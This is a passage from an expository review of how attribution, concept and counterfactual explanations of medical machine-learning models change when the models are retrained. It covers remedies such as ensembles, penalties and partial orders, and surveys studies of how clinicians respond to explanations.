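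Testing at another hospital exposed the pneumonia shortcut, because Indiana's X-rays contained no differences between hospitals that the model could use. Calculating the AUC separately for Mount Sinai and NIH also exposed it, without requiring new data. But this kind of test works only if it separates patients by the variable behind the shortcut. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients without error using their portable X-rays, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1 per cent against 32.8 per cent). A model developed and tested entirely at Mount Sinai could therefore still have a shortcut.

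A model can also pass an external test for the wrong reasons. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, warn that shortcuts may not reduce performance in new hospitals. Chest tubes are an obvious candidate for such a shortcut in detecting pneumothorax, since hospitals everywhere use them to treat it, so a useful test compares the model's performance on patients with and without a tube. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* instead changed the labels for patients from a hospital in Leeds so that other kinds of pneumonia also counted as positive. A COVID-19 detector that did just as well on this altered task would probably be detecting pneumonia in general.

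Comparing attributions inside and outside the relevant anatomy is quicker, and a strong attribution on a corner marker is a good reason to investigate. Attributions over the lungs are much less reassuring, because a heatmap can show that a network used the lungs without showing whether it detected haze or traces of a particular scanner. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes networks that were trained on X-rays cropped to the lungs and still learned to separate COVID-19 from pneumonia by differences between the sources of the images. In the hospital-recognition network, about 73 per cent of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. Each region of the final layer also receives information from the surrounding image, so this doesn't prove that the clue was inside the region.

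Whichever test a team chooses, the result applies to the network they tested. *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* examined a network for atrial fibrillation, using explanations that measure whether a named concept raises or lowers the prediction. An explanation could pass a check for confounding in one trained network, then reverse direction when the researchers retrained the same architecture from different starting weights. Of nine combinations of concept and network depth, three replicated across five trained networks, four showed signs of changing direction, and two were inconclusive.

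## Ways to obtain more stable explanations

A team that doesn't want its explanations to depend on one training run can train the same model several times and average the attribution maps. How much this helps depends on how well single maps already agree. In the simple model used earlier for the ECG maps, the correlation $r$ between two networks' maps is the proportion of each map's variance that the networks share. The other $1 - r$ is individual to each network and unrelated between networks. Averaging $M$ maps leaves the shared part alone and cuts the variance of the individual part to $(1 - r)/M$. Two such averages, each from its own set of $M$ networks, therefore have a correlation of

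$$\rho_M = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/M} = \frac{Mr}{1 + (M-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes with more questions. The table applies it to three correlations from the ECG networks of Arends and colleagues.

| Correlation of single maps | Average of 5 networks | Average of 10 networks | Networks needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
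| 0.29 (Guided Grad-CAM) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 23 |
| 0.52 (overall average) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 9 |
| 0.82 (SmoothGrad) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 2 |

These predictions are probably somewhat optimistic. The formula assumes that the maps from every pair of networks are equally correlated and that all the maps are on the same scale, so that no network dominates the average. It also applies to one patient at a time. If half the patients have a correlation of 0.24 and half 0.80, the mean is 0.52, but averages of ten networks would have a mean correlation of about 0.87, instead of the 0.92 predicted from 0.52. And if all the networks began from the same pretrained weights, the formula treats whatever those weights contribute as shared. A second team with a different pretrained network would have a different shared part, and averaging more networks within each team would not remove that difference.

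Averaging removes only what differs between networks. A shortcut that all of them use stays in the map, and so does the heartbeat outline that SmoothGrad may produce for any network. When explanations fall into opposing groups, their average may not describe any of the models. The one direct test on X-rays was discouraging because combining three oedema networks barely raised $C$, although $C$ can stay low even when two sets of maps look much alike.

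### Which model an averaged map explains

An average of ten explanations is not automatically an explanation of anything. For some attribution methods it does have an exact meaning, which Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, trace to earlier work. SHAP with fixed background patients and integrated gradients are linear in the model: the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. It follows that

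$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\phi(h_k, x) = \phi\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}h_k,\; x\Big)$$

where $\phi(h_k, x)$ is the list of attributions for model $h_k$ and patient $x$. The averaged map is the map of a different model, whose output is the average of the $M$ outputs.

In the example of two identical lab values, one patient's attributions were (2.2, −0.2) in run A and (0.2, 1.8) in run B. Their average is (1.2, 0.8), which correctly explains a model with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the hospital uses run A, the averaged explanation is wrong. It attributes 0.8 of the patient's score of 2.0 to the second lab value, but setting that value to zero would raise run A's prediction by 0.2.

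A team that shows averaged explanations should also use the averaged predictions, even though this requires running $M$ networks for every patient. Averaging may also improve accuracy. In a small regression experiment by Laberge and colleagues, five networks had typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62, while their averaged predictions had an error of 0.42.

The equality fails for gradient maps that discard the sign, and for Grad-CAM, which sets negative values to zero. It also fails if the ensemble decides by majority vote. Suppose three networks estimate a patient's risk at 45, 45 and 90 per cent, and the threshold is 50 per cent. The ensemble votes two to one against the disease, but an averaged SHAP map would explain the average risk of 60 per cent.

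### Ensembles that can abstain

Averaging gives every patient an answer, including those on whom the networks are evenly split. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, let the ensemble decline instead. Their target is the mode prediction, the class that the training procedure would produce most often if someone repeated it endlessly. A selective ensemble works as follows:

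1. Train $n$ models that differ only in a chosen source of randomness, such as the starting weights.
2. For each new case, count the votes and take the two classes with the most.
3. Use a two-sided binomial test to check whether tossing a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between these two classes.
4. If the p-value is at most $\alpha$, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

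Black and colleagues prove that, for any case, the probability of returning a class other than the mode prediction is at most $\alpha$. This bound guarantees consistency but not correctness, because most of the models may make the same mistake.

With $\alpha = 0.05$, an ensemble of ten needs at least nine votes for the same class to make a prediction, since a split of eight to two has a p-value of 0.11. An ensemble of 20 needs at least 15. An ensemble of five can never reach the threshold, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625, so the ensembles of five in the experiments abstained on every case. The paper correctly lists them as having no inconsistent predictions, but this result isn't useful because they made no predictions.

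The experiments used seven datasets, three of them medical: seizure recordings, doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and microscope images of colorectal tissue. The researchers trained 200 models for each image dataset and 500 for each of the others, and drew single models and ensembles from these pools. The second column of the table gives the share of test cases on which at least two single models disagreed.

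| Dataset | Single models disagree | Abstention, 10 models | Abstention, 20 models | Accuracy, 20 models, abstentions count as errors | Accuracy, ordinary ensemble of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Warfarin | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 67.0% | 68.8% |
| Colorectal tissue | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 92.1% | 93.8% |
| German credit | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% | 66.4% | 74.7% |

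When ensembles had ten or more models, no two of them gave different classes to the same test case. That result presumably leaves out cases where one ensemble answered and another abstained, which a user would also notice. Ensembles rarely abstained on the medical datasets, but they abstained more when single models often disagreed. On the German credit data, which has only 800 records, ensembles of 20 models still abstained on one case in six.

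The ensemble decides whether to abstain from the predicted classes alone, not the explanations. Twenty networks could all predict a seizure for 20 different reasons, and the ensemble would still predict a seizure with full confidence. Black and colleagues prove that such a mismatch between predictions and explanations is possible in principle. Their theorem is similar to that of Anders and colleagues, but it keeps only the two models' predicted classes the same, so their probabilities may differ.

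The study measured the actual disagreement between models using plain gradients, and compared it with a baseline of how much one model's explanations of different cases resemble each other. For seizures, two models' top-five lists for the same recording shared 12 per cent of their features, while one model's lists for two different recordings shared 14 per cent. Knowing which recording a list explained therefore did not help predict what a retrained model would highlight. Warfarin models agreed more, with an overlap of 67 per cent against a baseline of 37 per cent.

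Averaging the gradients within each ensemble roughly doubled agreement on the main measures. Black and colleagues describe the rise as linear in the number of models, but it can't stay linear because a correlation cannot exceed 1. By the formula above, each additional model should also help less than the one before. Abstaining raised agreement further on the German credit data. Part of that gain comes from excluding the least stable cases from the comparison, and the people in those cases get no explanation.

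### Training networks to explain alike

An ordinary ensemble averages whatever explanations its members happen to have. In their 2022 paper on health records, Watson and colleagues tried to make the members agree during training. Their explanation ensemble contains several sub-models that differ only in random seed or training order, plus a discriminator, a small network that looks at a SHAP explanation and guesses which sub-model it came from. The sub-models learn to predict the label and to fool the discriminator at the same time. Their loss is

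$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \Big[\text{CE}\big(m_i(x),\, y\big) - \beta\,\text{CE}\big(D(E_i(x)),\, i\big)\Big]$$

CE is cross-entropy, which is large when a model gives the right answer a low probability. The first term is sub-model $m_i$'s error on the true label $y$. The second is the discriminator $D$'s error in identifying sub-model $i$ from its explanation $E_i(x)$. Because of the minus sign, the sub-models' loss falls as the discriminator's error rises, and $\beta$, which was 0.1, sets the weight of this second term. Training alternates between the discriminator and the sub-models, with one epoch (a pass through the data) for each. Every epoch requires new SHAP values for every sub-model, which takes a lot of computation. The final ensemble averages the outputs of its ten sub-models.

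The next table compares explanation ensembles with single networks on six tasks. Besides $C$, it includes a second consistency score, 1 minus the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' explanations. Each cell lists the single-network value first.

| Task | $C$ | Jensen-Shannon consistency | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care deaths (MIMIC-IV) | 0.024 → 0.101 | 0.155 → 0.179 | 78.0 → 77.3 |
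| Diabetes, classification | 0.586 → 0.937 | 0.517 → 0.544 | 83.1 → 72.3 |
| Diabetes, regression | 0.527 → 0.600 | 0.354 → 0.656 | $R^2$ 0.59 → 0.55 |
| Breast cancer | 0.123 → 0.445 | 0.247 → 0.273 | 91.8 → 87.4 |
| DNA type | 0.343 → 0.556 | 0.281 → 0.341 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| Kingdom of organism | 0.222 → 0.294 | 0.347 → 0.394 | 85.3 → 89.1 |

$C$ rose on every task. On MIMIC-IV it rose by 315 per cent, from 0.024 to 0.101, but the practical improvement was small. A logistic regression could still tell two models' explanations apart about 95 per cent of the time, down from about 99 per cent.

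On diabetes classification, $C$ fell from about 71 per cent correct guesses to 53 per cent, which is close to chance, but accuracy also fell by nearly 11 percentage points. Watson and colleagues call the losses slight and put them all within 10 per cent of the original performance, but the loss on this task was slightly larger. An ordinary ensemble of ten kept its accuracy at 83.2 per cent. A hospital would need a very good reason to accept one extra error in every nine patients in exchange for more consistent heatmaps or bar charts.

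The second consistency score rose by only 5 per cent on the same task. The sub-models had trained against a classifier of explanations, and $C$ is the failure rate of another such classifier, so some of the improvement in $C$ may be specific to that kind of test.

Without learning anything useful, the sub-models can also produce attributions that the discriminator can't tell apart. If every sub-model gives all patients the same answer, all the attributions are zero. Watson and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe the training as inherently unstable. Moving partway towards this solution would produce a large fall in accuracy and a $C$ near 1, though the figures don't prove that this happened.

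Other results in the paper suggest that much of the benefit comes from averaging. One trained sub-model, picked at random and used alone, had a $C$ of 0.264 on diabetes classification, lower than an ordinary network's. The researchers also tried averaging the weights from the last ten training checkpoints of a single ordinary network, which takes much less computation. This raised $C$ on MIMIC-IV to 0.153, higher than the explanation ensemble's. It also raised $C$ on both diabetes tasks and breast cancer, but lowered it sharply on the two genetic tasks.

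Watson and colleagues expect their method to filter out spurious features because they assume that different sub-models pick up different ones. That may work for accidental correlations, but not for a strong shortcut such as the hospital in the pneumonia data. The loss rewards agreement on any feature, so it might even favour such a shortcut over several redundant signs of disease.

### Penalties, smooth networks and fine-tuning

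A simpler model can eliminate the instability, as deterministic logistic regression did in Miller and Blume's simulation when only the seed changed. Such a model doesn't help with raw images, but it often loses little accuracy on tables of clinical measurements, so it is a sensible first comparison for any network.

Networks can borrow some of this stability. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, studied what happens when an organisation retrains a network because its data have changed. They derived a limit on how far the weights can move:

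$$\lVert\theta_2 - \theta_1\rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{L\, d(D_1, D_2)}{\gamma}} + c$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the old and new weights, $d(D_1, D_2)$ is the distance between the old and new data, and $L$ measures how sharply the first model's loss responds to its inputs. The strength of the weight penalty is $\gamma$, and $c$ is a small constant. A stronger penalty keeps the new weights closer to the old ones, much as it pulled the two lab weights together. The proof assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum. Real networks don't satisfy this assumption, so the result is only a guide to what might help.

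A second result links changes in the weights to changes in the gradients, and shows that this link is weaker in smoother networks. The ReLU units in most networks have a sharp corner at zero. Softplus units replace the corner with a curve, and a setting called $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ above) controls how tight the curve is.

Meyer and colleagues tested both ideas on three tabular datasets, using networks with five layers of 50 units. One dataset, from the World Health Organization, recorded health and economic factors for different countries. The network predicted whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median. They trained the network on data from before 2012, then retrained it from scratch on all years.

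| Setting | Average change in gradients |
|---|---|
| ReLU, no penalty | 0.295 |
| ReLU, penalty 0.001 | 0.150 |
| ReLU, penalty 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Softplus ($\beta = 10$), penalty 0.001 | 0.102 |
| Softplus ($\beta = 5$), penalty 0.001 | 0.076 |

The hundredfold drop between the first and third rows may overstate the gain in stability, because a strong penalty also shrinks the gradients. If two gradients both shrink to a tenth of their size, so does the distance between them. But the lists of top-five features, which don't depend on scale, also agreed more often with stronger penalties and smoother units.

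The attribution method affected stability at least as much as the training did. On a loan dataset with 23 features, the researchers added noise to the training data, retrained the model, and checked whether both models had the same top five features with the same signs. The features and signs matched in 90 per cent of cases with SmoothGrad, 9 per cent with SHAP, 7 per cent with LIME and 1 per cent with plain gradients. SmoothGrad had been the least repeatable method on X-rays, so this ranking may not carry over to images.

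Meyer and colleagues did not test random seeds in these experiments. They kept the starting weights the same in both rounds because they knew that changing them makes attributions unstable. They advise using smooth units and the strongest penalty that doesn't reduce accuracy, and fine-tuning the old model where possible instead of starting again. Smaller learning rates, larger batches and fewer epochs also helped, because they left less room for the two training runs to diverge.

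Fine-tuning helps keep explanations consistent across updates, but it also preserves whatever the first run happened to learn. If a hospital fine-tunes run A on new patients whose two lab values are again identical, the predictions are already perfect, so the gradients are zero and the weights stay at 1.1 and −0.1. Doctors there would see the same explanations after every update, while doctors at a hospital that started from run B would see a different set, also unchanged by updates. Fixing the random seed has the same limitation.

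### Reporting only what good models agree on

An analyst can report only the points on which models already agree, instead of forcing them to agree. Laberge and colleagues rank one feature above another for a given patient only if every model in the Rashomon set does so. If the models disagree, the two features stay unranked, so the result is a partial order. *The Attribution Impossibility* showed that a ranking cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once, and this method gives up completeness.

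Five networks trained on simulated data with four features illustrate this. The true function treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ identically, $x_3$ matters less at the point being explained, and $x_4$ has no effect. Four networks ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$, and the second most accurate of the five did the reverse. Averaging the five networks' attributions ranked $x_2$ (4.65) above $x_1$ (3.90), although the true function gives no reason to. The data support only the partial order, in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ both rank above $x_3$, $x_3$ ranks above $x_4$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have no order between them.

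Laberge and colleagues also prove that any ranking in their partial order holds in the averaged attributions. Of the rankings in the averaged attributions, the partial order therefore keeps only those that hold in every good model.

One disagreeing model is enough to remove a ranking, so tolerating more error admits more models and leaves fewer rankings. Redundant features cause a worse problem. Some perfect models give the first of the two lab values a weight of zero, and others do the same to the second. Neither value could then rank above even a weak third feature, and a reader might conclude that neither matters. Treating the two as one feature avoids this, because their attributions add up to 2.0 in both run A and run B. But the analyst has to know which features belong together, which is easier with haemoglobin and haematocrit than with pixels.

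The method also needs access to the whole Rashomon set. Laberge and colleagues can search it for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for deep networks. For those, an analyst can only check whether the trained models' explanations agree, and the next model's explanation might differ.

### Scoring features over many refits

Laboratories that use attributions to choose genes or proteins need a ranking over all patients, not an explanation for each one. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, build stability into the score for such a ranking. They draw a bootstrap sample of the patients, fit a model, compute SHAP values for the patients left out of the sample, and add up the absolute values for each feature. After many repetitions, feature $j$ gets the score

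$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

$P_{0j}$ is the proportion of refits in which the feature's total was exactly zero, $m_j$ is the median of its nonzero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation. A gene whose total is never zero, with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, would score 50. A second gene with a higher median of 12 would score only 9.6 if its standard deviation were also 12 and its total were zero in a fifth of the refits.

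Xiang and colleagues tested the score on boosted trees fitted to simulated data with 600 cases and 1,000 features, ten of which carried a real signal. Eight of the ten real features ranked in the top 12, both with 1,000 refits and with only ten. A single SHAP run placed five there according to the results table (four according to the text) and assigned no importance to the strongest feature.

This is good evidence for refitting but weaker evidence for the formula, because the formula was compared with one unlucky SHAP run. A better comparison would be a plain average of SHAP values over the same refits. One LIME run placed six real features in the top 12, so single runs can do better than the SHAP run did. The bootstrap also changes the patients in every refit, so the score reflects sampling differences as well as training randomness.

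The argument for using few refits also has a gap. Xiang and colleagues prove that a feature's total is approximately normal if its attributions are independent from patient to patient. But all the patients in one refit share a model, and if that model does not use a feature, the feature's attribution is zero for every patient. This clearly happened in the simulation, where the weakest-ranked real feature had a total of zero in 37 per cent of refits. With more than 200 left-out patients in each refit, a total of zero would almost never occur if the attributions were independent. The totals of the strongest features looked normal in the simulation, so ten refits may be enough to find those features.

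### Concepts and counterfactuals

All these remedies keep feature attributions. Another possibility is to use a different kind of explanation that might depend less on the training run.

Concept explanations describe a prediction in clinical terms instead of by pixel or time point. A researcher collects ECG segments with and without an irregular rhythm, finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them, and tests whether moving in that direction raises the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation. Each network can have its own direction for the same concept, so explanations can agree even when the networks' internal layouts differ. But four of the nine results in *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* reversed between seeds. In one of them, irregular timing at the middle depth of the original network lowered the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation,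 the opposite of what a cardiologist would expect. Of the four retrained networks, one gave the same result, two showed a significant effect in the expected direction, and one showed no significant effect.

The researchers repeated each test with 200 random selections of example segments, so the choice of examples is unlikely to explain the reversals. Their rule was stricter about replication than about reversal, since all five networks had to agree for a result to replicate, but one significant disagreement was enough for a reversal. One of the three results they count as replicated does not meet this rule, because its effect in the original network was not significant. The other two, irregular timing and abnormal beats, come from the earliest depth tested and had the same sign in all five networks. Early layers might give more repeatable concept explanations, but five networks of one design,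 trained on 84 recordings, are too few to tell.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the patient's record that would have changed the prediction. In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Counterfactual Robustness Across Independently Trained Predictive Models*, Emekçi (2026) tested whether such changes still change the prediction after retraining. She trained five boosted-tree models with different seeds to predict readmission within 30 days for patients with diabetes. For each of 50 patients whose readmission all five models correctly predicted, she generated three counterfactuals per model, allowing changes only to length of stay and the numbers of laboratory tests, procedures and medications.

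On average, a counterfactual changed the prediction in 65 per cent of the five models, including the model it came from, where it works by design. Among the other four models the rate was about 56 per cent, and only 27 per cent of the counterfactuals worked in all five. This is to be expected, because the search looks for a small change and so tends to stop just past the decision threshold, where a slight shift of the threshold after retraining is enough to undo it. A search could go further past the threshold, or accept only changes that work in several retrained models, though it would then recommend larger changes.

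For the same patient, the sets of features changed by two models' counterfactuals had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.51. This figure is harder to interpret because the software is designed to produce varied counterfactuals, and three from a single model might overlap no more than that. When two models changed the same feature, they usually changed it in the same direction and by a similar amount. The study covers one dataset and models with a modest AUC of about 0.69, and Emekçi had to screen 121 patients to find 50 for whom the search succeeded in every model. Patients whose predictions are harder to change might have given worse results.

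## What unstable explanations mean for clinical use

How stable an explanation has to be depends on how it will be used. A developer looking for shortcuts needs very little stability. If a hospital's marker gets a strong attribution in the network about to go into use, the developer should cover the marker and see whether the prediction changes, even if nine retrained copies would not have relied on it. Finding nothing suspicious is less useful, because retrained copies can depend on a shortcut to different degrees, as the kidney-injury networks did. A developer who examines one copy and releases another could miss a fault in the released one.

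A doctor who asks why the software flagged a patient is also asking about one network. If someone typed a lactate of 40 instead of 4.0 and the explanation puts lactate first, the doctor can spot the error and discount the prediction, even if a network trained from another seed would have relied more on blood pressure. This doctor needs fidelity and little explainer noise, because a list of reasons that changes whenever someone reopens the record can't be used to check the prediction. The explanation must be much more stable across retraining if the doctor treats it as a clue to what is wrong with the patient, for example by looking for pneumonia where the heatmap is brightest.

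Researchers looking for new disease markers need the most stable explanations, because their claim is about the disease rather than the network. A marker should still appear when the network is retrained with new seeds and new samples of patients, and preferably also with another architecture and at another hospital. Arends and colleagues advise treating attribution maps as exploratory tools, and warn of confirmation bias when people pick out a few favourable examples. Training several networks makes it easier to select favourable results, even by accident, because researchers can pick the seed as well as the examples.

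A patient who asks for reasons may want to know how the hospital reached its decision. A faithful explanation of the network the hospital used answers that question, and it stays true after the hospital replaces the network. But if the patient wants to know what to change, the advice has to work in the next version too, and Emekçi's readmission counterfactuals often failed in retrained models.

A regulator reviewing a device assesses one version of its model, so the first concern is whether the explanations are faithful to that version. If the manufacturer plans to retrain the model, the regulator also needs to know whether the new explanations will resemble the ones under review.

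### The frozen-model reply

Several of these uses concern a single network, which suggests a reply to much of the worry about retraining. A hospital runs one network with fixed weights, and its doctors never see the networks trained from other seeds. The explanations those networks would have produced therefore have no bearing on the explanation the doctors see.

This is correct, and it is a good reason not to discard explanations merely because they differ between seeds, but it depends on the explanations being faithful to the network. A frozen network can have a heatmap that is perfectly repeatable but wrong about what the network used. The reply also fails when the weights change, or when someone uses the explanation to learn about anything other than the network.

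A model's weights change when its manufacturer updates it or when a hospital retrains it on its own patients. Hospitals can have good reasons to retrain. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI scans from 13 European centres, in which the models' AUC fell by an average of 0.05 on scans from a different scanner manufacturer or protocol. If every centre responded by retraining, each would have its own network and its own explanations. A doctor who worked at two centres could see different explanations for the same patient and might suspect that one model was faulty, even if both were equally good.

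Freezing a model's weights does not make its heatmaps reliable evidence about a disease, because the frozen network is only one of many that training could have produced. Miller and Blume warn that attempts to interpret such a model may reflect "an arbitrary draw from the solution space". Examining more patients does not solve this, because all the heatmaps still come from the same network. If a cardiologist finds the same part of the heartbeat highlighted in a hundred patients, a retrained network might highlight a different part in all hundred.

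### An update that leaves accuracy unchanged

Suppose a hospital uses a network to estimate each ward patient's risk of deteriorating within 24 hours, and shows nurses the SHAP values of the main features. After a year, the manufacturer retrains the network from scratch on data that includes the new admissions. The AUC is 0.84 before and after retraining, and the new version goes live overnight. The table shows one patient with pneumonia, whose measurements are the same on the days before and after the switch. The average predicted risk is 4 per cent in both versions, and the SHAP values are in percentage points.

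| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 24% | 25% |
| Breathing rate | 9 | 4 |
| Supplementary oxygen | 4 | 10 |
| Lactate | 4 | 4 |
| Heart rate | 2 | 2 |
| All other features | 1 | 1 |

Yesterday the model listed breathing rate as the main reason for the patient's risk score, and today the retrained model lists oxygen. A nurse who saw both lists could easily conclude that the patient now needs more oxygen, although nothing about the patient has changed. The hospital's usual monitoring would not detect the change in explanation, because the AUC is the same and the patient's predicted risk has hardly moved.

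The change may be harmless. Patients who breathe fast often receive oxygen, so the two features carry much of the same information. Together they account for 13 points in the old version and 14 in the new one. If the display had combined them into one reason, "breathing", the nurse would have seen almost no difference.

It could also matter a good deal. Suppose a nurse forgets to record the oxygen, and the software fills in an average value. If the effects simply add up, the risk falls to 20 per cent in the old version and 15 per cent in the new one. With an alert threshold of 18 per cent, only the old version would still raise an alert. The new version may also have learnt a local practice. If the hospital began giving oxygen to every patient waiting for a transfer to intensive care, the oxygen record would partly reflect a decision staff had already made.

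Nobody can tell from the two lists alone which of these possibilities is correct. The manufacturer should first rerun SHAP on each fixed version to check whether the difference is only explainer noise, and then train several more networks on the old data. If those networks give this patient's breathing rate anywhere from 3 to 10 points, a change of seed alone could have produced the new version's 4 points. If they all give it between 8 and 10, something in the update probably caused the change, and someone should find out what happened to the oxygen records.

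### How clinicians respond to explanations

Clinicians seem to want explanations, particularly attributions. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians from two American academic health systems. They used a network trained on 284,302 hospital admissions to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Each participant assessed five synthetic patients whom the network classified as high-risk. Participants first ranked the five features that best indicated the danger, then saw three explanations in random order and could change their ranking after each one.

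One explanation used integrated gradients, another was a counterfactual that replaced some of the patient's measurements with lower-risk ones, and the last was a rule listing conditions that were enough to keep the prediction high. The first three rows of the table show average agreement on a scale from −2 to +2.

| | Integrated gradients | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
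| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features re-ranked after seeing it | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The statements paraphrase the survey's questions. Integrated gradients did best on every row, and the differences were statistically significant after adjustment for factors such as viewing order and professional role, but they were modest. An average of 0.54 is about halfway between neutral and mild agreement. Participants re-ranked fewer than one feature per explanation on average, so many explanations must have left the ranking unchanged. The form came pre-filled with the participant's previous ranking, which may have discouraged changes.

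The study measured whether trust rose, but not whether the increase was justified. An expert had confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, and no participant saw a misleading explanation or one from a retrained network. Trust and understanding were also self-reported, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge.

Thirty of the 39 participants preferred to see only the few most important features. That is understandable on a busy ward, but short lists can make small differences between seeds look large, as in the earlier example with six features.

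Clinicians were less positive about heatmaps in a small ECG study, *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (Riek, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024). Three clinicians reviewed 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain. They first judged from the ECG alone whether a blocked artery was causing a heart attack, and then looked at a heatmap from a previously validated network. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the maps 0.96 on average for clinical relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness. Their confidence in the network's predictions was higher, at 1.71. The clinicians and the network were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.855 and 0.872, so this confidence may have come from the predictions rather than the maps.

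The clinicians noticed that the maps often emphasised leads I and aVL, even when other leads showed obvious signs of a heart attack. Riek and colleagues attribute this to the way the network's layers combine the 12 leads. Retraining the network with different seeds would be a simple test of that explanation. If the architecture is responsible, most of the retrained networks should emphasise the same two leads, whereas a quirk of one training run should disappear.

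A much larger trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. It randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states to see AI predictions with or without image-based explanations. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was the cause. They first assessed two patients without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0 per cent. They then assessed three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one.

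| Model | Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Explanations recovered only about 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), and even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the loss. The bias was also easy to see in the explanations. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who do not act on a heatmap over the wrong tissue will probably not notice when an update moves a heatmap from one part of the lungs to another.

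Explanations may also add little when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's predictions, and 88.5 per cent with SmoothGrad maps as well. The last gain was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence, so any benefit from practice would have made the maps look more helpful than they were.

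If explanations rarely change decisions, their instability rarely changes decisions either, which is somewhat reassuring. But participants in Brown and colleagues' study reported more trust after seeing explanations, and part of that trust could rest on explanations that another equally accurate network would not have produced.

None of these studies showed clinicians an explanation that changed because someone had retrained the model. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* has the closest design. In ten cases, clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then with the AI's suggested dose, and finally with the dose and a faulty explanation. The researchers made the faulty explanations by shuffling which contribution belonged to which feature, without telling the clinicians, and had experts check that no shuffled item matched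 a rare but plausible case. A retrained network would be a harder test because its explanations are likely to be plausible. Researchers could show clinicians the same patients twice, some weeks apart, with the same predictions but explanations from models trained with different seeds, and record whether anyone noticed or chose a different treatment.

### Validation or explanation

Results like these support Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current methods are unlikely to give clinicians trustworthy explanations for individual patients, and that rigorous internal and external validation is a more direct way to make sure a model is safe. Arends and colleagues also favour validation across diverse populations, and cite the earlier paper for an ambiguity in heatmaps. If a heatmap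 highlights the T wave, the part of the heartbeat in which the ventricles recover, the network could have used the wave's height, shape or timing. The map would look the same in all three cases, so a doctor can read a sensible reason into it that the network may not have used.

Borra and colleagues argue for keeping explanations partly because they let doctors check a prediction against medical knowledge and detect when the model relies on artefacts. The Jabbour trial is strong evidence that clinicians cannot be counted on to do this during ordinary work. Developers are better placed to do it because they can look at thousands of maps and test any suspicion by editing the images. Borra and colleagues also argue on ethical grounds that clinicians cannot justify or contest a recommendation they do not understand. An unstable explanation is a weak basis for doing either, but a clinician with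 no explanation can rely only on the model's track record.

Validation is clearly better evidence that a model works than explanations are, so a hospital that can have only one should choose validation. But D'Amour and colleagues' experiments suggest that a network's good result at an outside hospital does not automatically carry over to a retrained copy, so a manufacturer who relies on external validation instead of explanations has to repeat it after each retraining. Miller and Blume also want routine validation to check how stable individual patients' predictions are, and when two models are about equally accurate, they would make this stability a primary reason for choosing between them.

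Explanations can also guide validation. If the maps of several retrained networks differ mainly in how much weight they give to the time of a blood test, the team knows to test the model at a hospital with a different laboratory schedule. Overall accuracy at an outside hospital would not have shown the need for this test.

### What regulators require

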